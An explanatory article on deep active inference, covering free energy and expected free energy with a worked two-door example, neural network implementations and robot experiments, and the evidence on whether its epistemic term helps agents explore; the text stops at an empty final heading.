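# Deep active inference: Friston's framework with neural networks, and its safety claims

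## What does an active inference agent compute?

Active inference is a theory of how an agent, living or artificial, perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The agent uses a probability model of the world to infer what it cannot observe directly, and to choose actions that should bring about outcomes it prefers or reduce its uncertainty. In deep active inference, neural networks approximate the parts of this calculation that are too large to do exactly. Some of the theory's developers also expect a safety benefit. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". Judging that claim requires knowing what the agents calculate, which can be worked out by hand for a small problem.

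The theory began in neuroscience, where Karl Friston of University College London proposed the free-energy principle to explain perception, learning and action. Living things survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so they must rarely be in most of the states their bodies could be in. A fish out of water, for example, is in a very improbable state for a fish. This improbability is called surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation. According to the principle, any system that persists can be described as minimising its free energy, which is an upper bound on its surprise. In *The free-energy principle* (2010), Friston used the idea to connect several existing theories of the brain, which he thought all described optimising the same quantity under different names. He and others later applied the principle to the brain's evolution and development, and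 then to life in general. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* briefly covers this history.

The principle is too broad to program directly, so active inference adds an explicit model, a method for updating beliefs and a rule for choosing actions. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard version, in which time moves in steps and the world has finitely many states. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) separates active inference from the principle and does without the "expected free energy" that most active inference agents use to plan.

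### From observation to belief

An agent's generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states s that cause them. If someone feels warmth, the warmth is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. For a world that changes over time, the standard model consists of three tables, which give the probability of each starting state, of each transition between states under each action, and of each observation in each state.

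An agent is in a room with a left door and a right door, and food is equally likely to be behind either one. A cue points to one door and is right 90% of the time. The hidden state is the location of the food, and the observation is the direction of the cue. The joint probability that the food is on the left and the cue points left is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The joint probability that the food is on the right and the cue points left is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the agent sees the cue point left, it can use Bayes' rule to divide 0.45 by the total probability of that observation, 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and conclude that the food is on the left with probability 0.9.

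The total, written p(o), is the model evidence, and it causes the trouble. Here it is the sum of two numbers, but in a realistic model it is a sum over every possible history of hidden states. Variational inference, a standard technique in statistics, avoids the sum by turning inference into optimisation. The agent holds an approximate belief q(s) and adjusts it to make the variational free energy as small as possible:

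F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

E_q stands for the average over hidden states, weighted by the current belief. Nothing in the formula requires p(o). But because p(o, s) = p(s|o) p(o), the same quantity also equals

F = D_KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. F therefore never falls below −ln p(o), which is the surprise, and an agent that lowers F by changing its belief moves that belief towards the exact Bayesian answer. Splitting the joint probability the other way, into p(o|s) p(s), gives a third expression:

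F = D_KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

The first term is complexity, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second is accuracy, which measures how well the belief explains the observation. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so the best belief explains the observation with as little change from the prior as possible.

In the two-door room, suppose the agent sees the cue point left but ignores it, keeping its belief at 50:50. Complexity is zero and accuracy is −1.204, so F is 1.204 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If the agent moves its belief to 0.9, complexity rises to 0.368, but accuracy rises to −0.325 and F drops to 0.693. No belief gives a lower F, because this value is ln 2, the surprise of an observation with probability one half. In larger models, as Da Costa and colleagues noted in 2020, the exact answer usually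 can't be computed, so nobody can generally know how far F is above the surprise.

The agent also learns the entries in its tables by minimising F, but more slowly. In discrete models, it does this by counting. If the cue pointed left and the agent ends the trial believing with probability 0.9 that the food was on the left, it adds 0.9 to its count for a left-pointing cue with food on the left, and 0.1 to its count for a left-pointing cue with food on the right.

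Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that F is the loss machine-learning researchers already minimise when they train variational autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. Active inference differs in how its agents choose actions.

### Scoring actions before taking them

Variational free energy needs an observation, and the future has not supplied one yet. The agent instead takes each candidate policy π, here a sequence of actions, and uses its model to predict what it would observe. It then averages over those predictions. The resulting score is the expected free energy, and lower is better:

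G(π) = −E[ln p_C(o)] − E[D_KL(q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π))]

Both averages are over the observations the agent predicts under the policy. The first, pragmatic value, is the average log probability of those observations under p_C, the agent's prior preferences. The second, epistemic value, is the average amount by which an observation would shift the agent's beliefs about hidden states. G is the negative of their sum, so a policy can score well by leading to preferred outcomes or by being informative. Researchers disagree about where the epistemic term comes from, and *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) is a recent contribution to that debate.

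The literature uses a second form just as often:

G(π) = D_KL(q(o|π) ‖ p_C(o)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

The first term, risk, is the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation if the agent knew the hidden state (H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution). The agent tends to go to places where observations are clear, because ambiguity is low there. Da Costa and colleagues (2024) compare this to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight.

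Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025) prove in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* that the two forms are equal. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, and the negative of pragmatic value equals that same entropy plus the risk. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the entropy and leaves risk plus ambiguity.

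Some researchers attach preferences to hidden states instead of observations, which adds a further divergence to the risk. When the agent is also uncertain about the entries in its tables, there is a third term, which *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) calls novelty. Novelty is the information that a plan is expected to yield about the model's parameters. The paper subtracts it from risk plus ambiguity, so an agent will also try things to learn how its world works.

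### Preferences in place of reward

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent by trial and error, the environment returns a number called the reward and the agent learns to collect as much of it as possible. An active inference agent instead has a probability distribution over outcomes, which assigns high probability to the ones it should seek. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, these preferences are part of the agent and go with it from one environment to the next, whereas reward is part of the environment, so every environment has to provide its own.

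Da Costa and colleagues put the preferences inside the generative model, so the agent optimistically expects to observe what it wants and acts to make that expectation come true. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep p_C separate from the model, as do the formulas above. In living things, evolution supplies some of the preferences, such as a body temperature near 37°C, and experience does not revise them. Somebody has to choose an artificial agent's preferences or design a way to learn them, which Mazzaglia and colleagues concede can be problematic.

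Nuijten and colleagues note that the preference distribution can be read as proportional to an exponentiated reward. In that case ln p_C(o) is the reward minus a constant, so pragmatic value is expected reward minus the same constant. The scale of the reward still matters. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change how an agent that only maximises expected reward ranks its options, but it may change an active inference agent's ranking, because differences in pragmatic value between options grow tenfold while information gain stays the same size.

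### One cycle in the two-door room

An agent runs the same loop at every step. It receives an observation, updates its belief by minimising F, computes G for each policy, and acts. To get from scores to an action it uses a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

P(π) = exp(−ζG(π)) / Σ exp(−ζG(π′))

The sum runs over all policies, and ζ is a precision parameter. At high precision the agent nearly always chooses the policy with the lowest score, and at very low precision it acts almost at random. Van Oostrum and colleagues have the agent draw a policy from this distribution, carry out its first action, discard the rest and start again.

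Suppose the doors are locked for one more step, so the agent can only look at the cue or wait. Looking will show the cue pointing left or right, and waiting will show nothing. The designer gives these three observations equal preference, one third each, and sets ζ to 1. Before looking, the agent's uncertainty about the food is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. After looking, it will be 0.325 nats, whichever way the cue points. Looking yields 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information, and waiting yields none. Pragmatic value is the same for both, so the softmax gives looking a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.368), or about 0.59. If ζ were 5, the probability would be 0.86.

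The second form of G gives the same totals. Looking has a risk of 0.405 and an ambiguity of 0.325, which sum to 0.731 when added before rounding. Waiting has a risk of 1.099 and no ambiguity, since the agent is certain to see nothing. Looking, the informative action, is therefore more ambiguous than waiting, but its total is lower because it has less risk. The result in this room doesn't fit the shorthand in Da Costa and colleagues' 2020 paper, which describes minimising risk as exploitation and minimising ambiguity as exploration.

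Now suppose the designer prefers each cue observation 0.5 nats less than seeing nothing, perhaps because looking uses up battery. The information is still worth 0.368 nats, so waiting scores 0.132 nats better than looking, and the probability of looking falls to 0.47. A designer could also discourage looking by accident. Someone who considers looking and waiting equally good might give each half of the total preference. Looking has two possible observations, so each gets a quarter while seeing nothing gets a half, and the probability of looking is only 0.42. How much the agent explores therefore depends on the designer's preferences as well as on epistemic value.

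Suppose the agent looks and the cue points left. Its belief that the food is on the left moves to 0.9, as before, and the doors unlock. If the designer sets the agent's preference for finding food over finding an empty space at 3 nats, the left door has an expected advantage of 2.4 nats over the right. Opening either door would reveal where the food is, so the epistemic terms cancel. Between the two doors, the agent picks the left with probability 0.92.

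Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that is always right. With four actions and two steps, there are 16 policies. Those that begin at the cue have a combined probability of 0.30, compared with 0.27 for those that begin at each arm. Even once the cue has removed all doubt, the agent goes to the correct arm with a probability of only 0.52, because a softmax at low precision follows the scores loosely. Oddly, the most likely single policy at the start is to go to the cue and then choose the cue again, because the usual approximation scores each time step separately and so counts the same information twice.

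### Why exact calculation fails

Sixteen policies are easy to score, but four actions give 4^n policies over n steps, which is about a million for ten steps and more than a trillion for twenty. Fixed sequences are also a poor way to plan around information, because they can't include instructions such as "look, then open whichever door the cue indicates". An agent that plans for such contingencies has to branch on every possible observation as well as every action, so its tree grows even faster.

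Pruning reduces the computation slightly by letting an agent stop evaluating a policy once its score is much worse than the best so far, but Da Costa and his co-authors accept that this is not enough for long horizons. Other researchers have used tree search and dynamic programming. Nuijten and colleagues recast the planning problem as variational inference and split it up over time. They report that this works in DoorKey-8x8, a small grid puzzle with a locked door, which earlier table-based active inference methods could not handle.

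Even with better planning, the size of the tables remains an obstacle. A black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 2^4096 possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 1,233 zeros. No table can hold a probability for each of them in every hidden state, and no agent can compute epistemic value by averaging over every image it might see next. Nor can a designer specify preferences by assigning a probability to each image. With a camera, it is also not obvious what the hidden states should be, so the agent may have to learn them. Deep active inference uses neural networks for these tasks, approximating the distributions that are too large for a table.

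## How do neural networks scale it, and how well do the agents perform?

A table stores a probability for every case in advance, while a neural network calculates one when the agent needs it. This makes camera images manageable, because the network has a fixed number of weights however many images are possible. It can also respond sensibly to a new image if it resembles the ones in training. A deep active inference agent can have up to five networks:

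- An encoder, q(s|o), turns an observation into a belief about the hidden state. The belief is usually a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), so the network only has to output a mean and a variance for each hidden variable.
- A decoder, p(o|s), replaces the table of observation probabilities. It takes a hidden state and outputs the observation to expect, such as an image.
- A transition network, p(s′|s, a), replaces the table of transitions. It takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a distribution over the next hidden state.
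- A policy network, q(a|s), outputs a probability for each action, so the agent can act without scoring every sequence of actions.
- A value network, G(s, a), estimates the total expected free energy that will follow from an action, so the agent doesn't have to simulate the future.

The encoder, decoder and transition network are trained together to minimise the variational free energy F. The accuracy term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the observation from the encoder's belief, and the complexity term penalises any gap between that belief and the transition network's prediction.

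The encoder performs amortised inference. The agent in the two-door room had to minimise F afresh for every observation, which takes many steps when the observations are images and there are many hidden variables. Training an encoder does that work in advance, so the network can then output a belief in a single pass. Ueltzhöffer (2018) notes in *Deep Active Inference* that amortisation assumes one fixed function can turn observations into good beliefs, which limits how far inference can adapt to context. If an observation is unlike anything in training, the encoder may output a poor belief, and the agent has no second step to correct it. Policy and value networks amortise planning in the same way.

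### The first three designs

Ueltzhöffer's agent, first described in a 2017 preprint, learned to solve the mountain car problem, in which a car in a valley has to reach a point on the right-hand slope. Its engine can push with a force of at most 0.03, but the slope pulls back with 0.05, so the car must first reverse up the opposite side to gain momentum.

Ueltzhöffer put the goal into the agent's prior. One of the ten hidden variables always encoded the car's position, and a fixed prior on that variable made the agent expect to be at the target for the last ten of 30 time steps. F was then high whenever the car was elsewhere. Ordinary gradient descent could not train this agent, because its actions affect F through the physics of the world, which are not given to the agent. Ueltzhöffer used evolution strategies instead. Each round drew 10,000 sets of weights around a current average, ran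 each set in the simulator, and moved the average towards the sets with low F. After about 250 rounds, the agent stopped driving straight at the slope and began to swing left first. All 30,000 rounds took less than three and a half hours on a desktop computer.

A network maps the agent's current belief directly to an action, without planning or using expected free energy to score policies. Mixing goals with physics in one model also led to wrong predictions. When Ueltzhöffer used the trained model to predict the car's path from a delayed copy of the usual actions, for the first ten steps it predicted that the car would stay where it was, despite a strong push to the left. Ueltzhöffer attributes this to overly strong prior expectations about position and to the agent having experienced little beyond its own best route.

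*Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (Millidge, 2019) brought expected free energy back as a value function. An action's total score is the current step's score plus the score of everything after it, so Millidge trained a value network to make its estimate for the present match the current step's score plus its own estimate for the next step. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also uses this technique, which is called bootstrapping. A policy network then learned to match a softmax over the estimates while keeping its actions as varied as possible. Millidge used the reward as the log preference.

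Millidge tested the agent on three control tasks from the standard OpenAI Gym collection: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-jointed pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a rocket (Lunar Lander). At each step the agent received between four and eight numbers that fully described the situation, so it had no hidden states to infer and Millidge left out the encoder and decoder. On CartPole its average score over 20 runs reached the maximum of 500, ahead of Q-learning and actor-critic, another standard method. But most runs of every method reached 500 and a few collapsed to almost nothing, so the average mainly reflects how many runs failed. The agent also did better than the baselines on Acrobot. On Lunar Lander it was comparable with Q-learning and actor-critic but worse than policy gradients, which use actual returns instead of a bootstrapped estimate.

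Millidge then removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered. Removing the epistemic term hardly changed performance on any task, but removing the entropy term, which keeps actions varied, lowered the CartPole average to about the level of actor-critic. Reinforcement learning researchers had already been adding entropy terms for the same reason, so the agent's best result is not evidence for the distinctive part of active inference. However, the experiment was a weak test of epistemic value because the tasks needed little deliberate exploration, and the agent measured epistemic value by the transition network's prediction error, which fell almost to zero long before the policy had finished learning.

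*Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which Friston co-authored, stays closer to the theory. Its agent uses Monte Carlo sampling to estimate pragmatic value, information gain about hidden states and information gain about the model's own parameters. It averages over a few simulated futures instead of every possible one, and in places it uses a single sample. To represent uncertainty about its parameters, the agent switches off random units in its networks on each pass and treats variation in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

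The agent plans with tree search, which extends the most promising sequences of actions rather than all of them. A "habitual" policy network learns to reproduce the planner's choices and suggests which branches to try first. The search stops when one action is clearly ahead or the agent reaches its computation limit.

The agent worked from images. In one task it moved shapes around a flat screen and sorted them by type. In the other, set in a 3D test environment called Animal-AI, it approached green objects and avoided red ones, and it could continue for a short time after the picture went dark. Learning Animal-AI from its own behaviour took a lot of computation, so the agent trained on data generated by a simple rule of moving towards the greenest pixels. On the sorting task, Fountas and colleagues compared three versions of the agent with a baseline agent that only maximised reward. The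 active inference agents explored more and predicted rewards better, but collected about as much reward as the baseline. The researchers concede that for maximising reward, the full expected free energy may have no advantage over reward alone. They intended the agent as a model of biological cognition, and chose not to compare it with the best reinforcement learners.

Planning was also slow. Producing the learning curves took about four days per agent with the full tree search, compared with ten hours when the agent looked one step ahead or followed its habits. The design also gave up exactness by using Gaussian beliefs, estimating averages roughly from samples, and searching only some of the possible futures.

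### How different is this from Dreamer?

Dreamer, a reinforcement learner introduced by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, has nearly the same parts as a deep active inference agent. Its encoder, decoder and transition network train together on the same kind of variational bound as F. Its policy and value networks learn from futures that the transition network simulates. An extra network predicts reward, in place of an active inference agent's prior preferences. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) note in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* that Dreamer also simulates futures and scores them, but that its developers don't describe this as minimising free energy.

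Dreamer and active inference agents differ mainly in their objectives. Dreamer's policy network maximises predicted reward, and later versions add a bonus for varied actions. An active inference agent's objective also rewards gaining information. The two objectives nearly coincide if the designer sets the log preferences equal to the reward and the agent has almost nothing to learn, which was roughly the case in Millidge's experiments.

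Even the epistemic term is not exclusive to active inference, since reinforcement learning researchers have also given agents bonuses for prediction error and information gain. Millidge argues that active inference derives its bonus from the theory while others add theirs ad hoc, but accepts that a different bonus might produce better exploration. When a deep active inference agent beats a reinforcement learner, the cause could therefore be the objective, the network design or the training data. Only an experiment that changes the objective alone can show whether the objective is responsible.

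### A robot that plans with 64 actions

In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) applied the method to a real robot arm. The arm stood at a table with a dish, a pot with a lid, a pan and one or two coloured balls. A camera supplied images of 64 by 80 pixels. People operated the arm by remote control to demonstrate eight behaviours, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan or opening the lid. The agent learned from these demonstrations rather than by trial and error.

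Scoring every possible sequence of joint movements would be hopeless, so Fujii and Murata divided the problem among three models:

- The world model has an encoder, a decoder and transition networks at two speeds. The slow hidden states should follow the overall progress of the task, such as where the balls are, and the fast ones should follow momentary details.
- The action model compresses 50 time steps of movement, or ten seconds, into one of 64 codes called abstract actions.
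- The abstract world model predicts the slow hidden state that each abstract action would lead to, jumping ahead 50 steps at once.

The designer gives the robot a goal image. The agent computes expected free energy for all 64 abstract actions, chooses the action with the lowest value, converts it back into joint movements and carries them out. Scoring the 64 options takes 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds if the world model simulates each sequence step by step.

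The robot succeeded in 70.7% of 164 trials, compared with 24.4% for a diffusion policy, a common method for learning movements from demonstrations. Removing the two speeds from the world model reduced success to 51.2%, and removing the abstract world model reduced it to 37.2%, so both contributed a lot. But none of these comparisons removes the epistemic term, so they can't show whether the objective of active inference helped. Most failures happened because the world model wrongly predicted success. For example, the gripper sometimes closed on nothing and the robot went on to "place" the missing ball.

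The active inference agent had a much smaller advantage over the diffusion policy on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, succeeding in 37.5% of trials compared with 34.8%. It opened and closed a drawer 93.8% of the time but never managed to switch a light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did in 52.6% of trials.

The exploration test was very limited. Fujii and Murata put the blue ball in the pan and closed the lid of the pot, so the robot could not know whether the pot contained a red ball. They compared only two of the 64 abstract actions, moving the blue ball to the goal and opening the lid. A precision parameter sets how strongly the robot prefers the goal image. At a precision of 100 it moved the ball, and at 0.0001 it opened the lid.

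In their published scores, opening the lid provided about 1.5 nats more information than moving the ball, but its preference score was worse by about 1,000 nats per unit of precision. The robot would therefore look inside the pot only at a precision below a roughly estimated 0.0015. The experiment shows that the epistemic term can change the robot's choice if the preferences are given little enough weight. Fujii and Murata acknowledge that they set the precision by hand and did not test whether exploring helps the robot complete a task.

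### Claims about larger systems

Researchers can also connect active inference with larger systems by reinterpreting existing agents. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a type of world model associated with Yann LeCun. It encodes each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the next embedding without reconstructing the image. The network could predict perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, so designers add a second term to the loss to prevent this collapse.

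Arnez and Gomez-Villa prove that with one such term, SIGReg, the training loss is exactly a variational free energy. SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in every direction. An older term, VICReg, does not guarantee that the loss is an upper bound on surprise. The proof assumes that SIGReg succeeds perfectly, which requires unlimited samples. It also assumes that the encoder adds a small constant noise, which real JEPA encoders don't do.

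The correspondence extends to planning. A JEPA planner usually selects actions whose predicted embedding is close to that of a goal image, and this distance plays the role of pragmatic value. Some planners also train several transition networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty, which corresponds to information gain about parameters. According to Arnez and Gomez-Villa, no current JEPA planner computes information gain about hidden states. They leave it to later work to test whether adding this term would help. The success of JEPA systems is therefore weak evidence for active inference, since they succeed without one of its characteristic terms.

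Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026), again including Friston, make a more ambitious claim in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*. They argue that robots and self-driving cars fail in unfamiliar situations because they lack the kind of reasoning that active inference provides. A scaling law for language models usually relates performance to a quantity such as computation or data, but the "law" in this paper is a rule for changing an agent's policy. The agent follows its trained habits until its surprise passes a threshold, then uses expected free energy to choose its actions.

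The experiment simulates a car at a crossing. Its 64 states combine four distances, four speeds, two traffic-light colours and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, and the car can speed up, slow down or keep its speed. During training, pedestrians appeared only at red lights, but in the test one stepped out on green. The proposed agent stopped, waited and then drove on, succeeding in 100% of episodes. Q-learning succeeded in 3% and a Bayesian reinforcement learner in 5%.

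The difference is large, but it comes from one kind of surprise in a very small world. The agent also started with a prior preference against hitting pedestrians, and its model already had a state for a pedestrian at a green light. To handle a situation outside the 64 states, the agent would need a way to expand its model, which Hashash and colleagues leave for other work. The experiment also doesn't use deep active inference, because the agent uses tables and learns its habits through Q-learning. It gives some support to replanning when surprised, but no evidence that the method scales.

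Mainstream systems work on a different scale, and Hashash and colleagues describe two of them. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns a world model from video and a small amount of robot data, and can then plan in new environments without a reward for each task. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 controls robots with a general model of vision, language and action, and can combine skills from training to do new tasks in unfamiliar places. Hashash and colleagues object that V-JEPA 2 plans slowly and that π0.7 needs human help when a task is too different from its training.

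Deep active inference researchers are still working on much smaller problems. *JAXbounce* (2026) offers a game similar to Pong as a benchmark for active inference "beyond low dimensional environments", and its agent that plays from pixels relies on a pretrained encoder. Fujii and Murata's robot chooses among behaviours that people demonstrated at a single table. Neither their study nor Hashash and colleagues' study compares its agent with V-JEPA 2 or π0.7.

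## Do these agents handle uncertainty better?

The case for active inference is strongest when an agent has to find something out before it can succeed. Designers of reinforcement learners for such tasks often add a curiosity bonus to the reward and must choose its size. An active inference agent needs no bonus, because expected free energy already includes epistemic value, in the same unit as pragmatic value. Epistemic value also falls as the agent learns, since looking again at something it already knows yields no new information. Noise has no epistemic value because it carries no information about any hidden state. A bonus for prediction error, however, can keep an agent watching television static forever, since static is hard to predict.

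This argument would fail in theory if curiosity doesn't follow from minimising free energy, because epistemic value would then be just an exploration bonus added to the objective. Even if curiosity does follow, the argument could fail in practice, because the epistemic term might not help agents do better.

### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

The usual derivation is short. Systems that persist minimise free energy, so an agent choosing a policy should expect to minimise free energy in the future too. Since the future is uncertain, it minimises expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that the last step doesn't follow. They took the variational free energy F, moved it to a future time and averaged it over the observations the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

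FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Here p̃ is the agent's model, biased towards the outcomes it prefers. In the same notation, expected free energy is

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The formulas differ in one place. FEF uses the belief the agent will hold after the observation, as F does, while G uses the belief it holds beforehand. The difference between them is the expected shift in belief, which is the information gain:

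G(π) = FEF(π) − E[D_KL(q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π))]

Extending F into the future therefore doesn't produce epistemic value. Getting G requires subtracting the information gain. Unlike F, G isn't an upper bound on surprise. It is normally lower than the expected surprise of future observations under the agent's preferences, and the gap grows with how much the agent expects to learn.

Millidge and colleagues also argue that an agent minimising FEF would avoid information, because FEF can be written as an accuracy term plus the information gain. That conclusion depends on holding accuracy fixed. If p̃(o, s) is p_C(o) q(s|o, π), the form they use to derive epistemic value in G, the information-gain term cancels and FEF is the negative of pragmatic value, so the agent would be indifferent to information. In the two-door room with equal preferences, FEF is 1.099 nats for both looking and waiting, so the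 agent would look half the time, compared with 59% under G.

They propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, defined as the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers. It keeps the information gain and reduces to F once an observation arrives, so one objective can cover both perception and planning. It also favours uncertain observations, and would make the agent in the two-door room look two-thirds of the time. They dispute the claimed origin of epistemic value but don't object to using it.

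### Putting curiosity into the model

The variational planning method that handled DoorKey-8x8 also offers a reply to that objection. Nuijten and colleagues, at Eindhoven University of Technology, released the first version in April 2025, with Bert de Vries as lead author, and a refined version in 2026. They keep the formula for F and change the model. As well as the agent's preferences, they add three "epistemic priors", which raise the probability of:

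- plans that keep many future states possible
- states that produce clear observations
- observations that are informative about the model's parameters

With these priors, F equals the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity penalty and a constant. The agent can then plan by minimising F, without a separate procedure for scoring plans.

This is only a partial answer to Millidge and colleagues. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors so that G would result, and that the priors depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to compute, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* proves that the new objective equals the original F plus a set of entropy terms. Without those terms, minimising F gives standard inference with no curiosity. Proper planning also needs a correction from outside active inference,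 which stops the agent from assuming that chance events will turn out in its favour.

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) finds that expected free energy, G, lacks the structure of a proper variational free energy. The obvious way to restore that structure doesn't help, because it adds a term that exactly cancels the one describing how hidden states produce observations. Designers therefore still add curiosity to the objective, although the recent work gives them a systematic way to do it.

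They also still have to control its strength, which depends on the scale of the preferences, as the two-door room showed, and on the score an agent assigns to the end of its planning horizon. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), that score governs the trade-off between exploration and conservatism.

An approximation can accidentally remove an agent's curiosity. Agents that learn their tables by counting usually treat beliefs about parameters as independent of states and observations to keep the updates simple. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, points out that under this assumption an imagined observation can't change the agent's beliefs about its parameters, so the expected information gain is zero. Waldeck fixes this by giving each step of the plan its own copy of the parameter beliefs.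 In two grid puzzles where an agent had to learn its model to find the safe route, the modified agent reached the goal in every episode.

### Where the epistemic term helps

The Eindhoven group's experiments are useful because they vary the objective while keeping the rest of the agent nearly the same. Nuijten and colleagues tested three environments, and *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* tested three more. The "reward only" agents below have the planning correction but no epistemic terms.

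| Environment | What the agent needs to find out | Reward only | With epistemic terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | Which arm has the reward | 52% success | 100% success |
| Reactivity Maze | Which of two locations is the goal | 17% success | 100% success |
| DoorKey-8x8 | Where the key and door are | 89% success | 89% success |
| Frozen Lake | Where the holes are | 54.5% success | 95.9% success |
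| RockSample | Which rocks are good | 1.00 average reward | 4.01 average reward |
| Wumpus World | Where the pits, monster and gold are | 5.5% success | 40.7% success |

The epistemic terms made a large difference in five of the six environments. They made none in DoorKey, the largest of the first three, because an agent walking around the rooms sees the key and door anyway. In RockSample, an agent can use a time step to check a rock from a distance. Only the full active inference agent did so, and it collected 98.7% of the good rocks, while the others walked straight to the exit. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2025) had introduced an earlier algorithm that did as well as the full agent on Frozen Lake but never checked a rock. It rewarded clear observations but left out novelty, the information gained about parameters.

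An agent that seeks information also needs to be able to plan how to use it. In the Reactivity Maze, a cue reveals the goal, but the agent then restarts from a random location, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. Standard active inference, which scores fixed sequences of actions, visited the cue in only 66% of episodes and reached the goal in 61%. Sophisticated Inference, a version that uses tree search to plan a response to each possible outcome, reached the goal in 94%. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) separated information seeking from this kind of planning in the same maze and found that neither was sufficient alone.

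Reward alone can be enough to make an agent explore, if the agent plans for what it will learn. In the Reactivity Maze, such an agent could expect a reward of 1 by using the cue, compared with 0.33 for the safe option. In the two-door room, following the cue raises the chance of finding food from 0.5 to 0.9. With a preference of 3 nats for food, that is worth 1.2 nats, more than three times the cue's epistemic value of 0.368 nats. The reward-only agents in these experiments couldn't plan this way. They could make later actions depend on their location but not on what a cue or check had revealed, so information had no use in their plans. The epistemic term made up for this by sending the agent to the cue, after which it could plan again with the answer.

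Planning of that kind quickly requires too much computation, so a substitute that needs less is useful. Epistemic value is an inexact substitute because it counts everything the agent could learn about its hidden states and parameters, whether or not it helps the agent achieve its goals.

Handling uncertainty can also mean acting carefully. *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten, 2025) compares two agents controlling a simulated robot that had to reach a target. Neither agent knew at first how the controls affected the robot's movement. Both used the same learning model, but one minimised expected free energy and the other a standard control cost. The standard controller used full power throughout and arrived sooner, but struggled to stop on the target. The active inference agent made very small movements at first and larger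 ones as its uncertainty fell. It arrived later, but with a better model, and eventually got closer to the target.

Kouw and colleagues interpret the small movements as a form of caution. Their formula suggests that this caution comes from the pragmatic term, which penalises a wide spread of predicted positions around the goal, rather than from epistemic value, which in this model rewards actions with uncertain results. The standard cost function used only the average predicted position. The experiment is good evidence for taking uncertainty into account when pursuing a goal, but a controller could do that without seeking information.

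### The agent that kept choosing "down"

Unlike these agents, deep agents have to estimate epistemic value with neural networks, and they often use a proxy. The agent in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), for example, uses disagreement among an ensemble of models instead of computing epistemic value directly.

In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built a deep agent one piece at a time. They started with an encoder and decoder, then added a transition network, a critic network to score actions, and finally a policy network. For the versions that chose actions, they tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting an action. They tested the agents on dSprites, the shape-sorting task that Fountas and colleagues had also used, and only those that maximised reward solved it.

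To find out why, the paper compared two agents that had a critic but no policy network and differed only in the epistemic term. Most layers of their networks learned very similar representations, but the transition network of the agent that minimised expected free energy was confident about only one action, moving down.

That agent was stuck in a feedback loop. Its epistemic term measured the gap between the transition network's prediction and the encoder's belief after seeing the next image, and the agent favoured actions that made this gap small. Repeating "down" trained the transition network to predict its results better, which shrank the gap and made the agent favour "down" even more. "Down" was also the best single action to repeat, since its average reward was zero and every other action's was negative. The agent therefore never gathered enough data about the other actions. The reward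 maximiser kept choosing left and right, learned their effects and solved the task.

The gap between prediction and updated belief is the information gain. G rewards a large gap, so an agent that seeks a small one has the sign reversed and behaves like the information-avoiding agent that Millidge and colleagues described. The failure is therefore poor evidence against seeking information. But correcting the sign may not fix the agent, because a badly trained transition network also produces a large gap, even when there is little to learn about the world. Champion and colleagues conclude that how to formulate epistemic value in deep active inference is still an open question.

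### AXIOM's scores with and without curiosity

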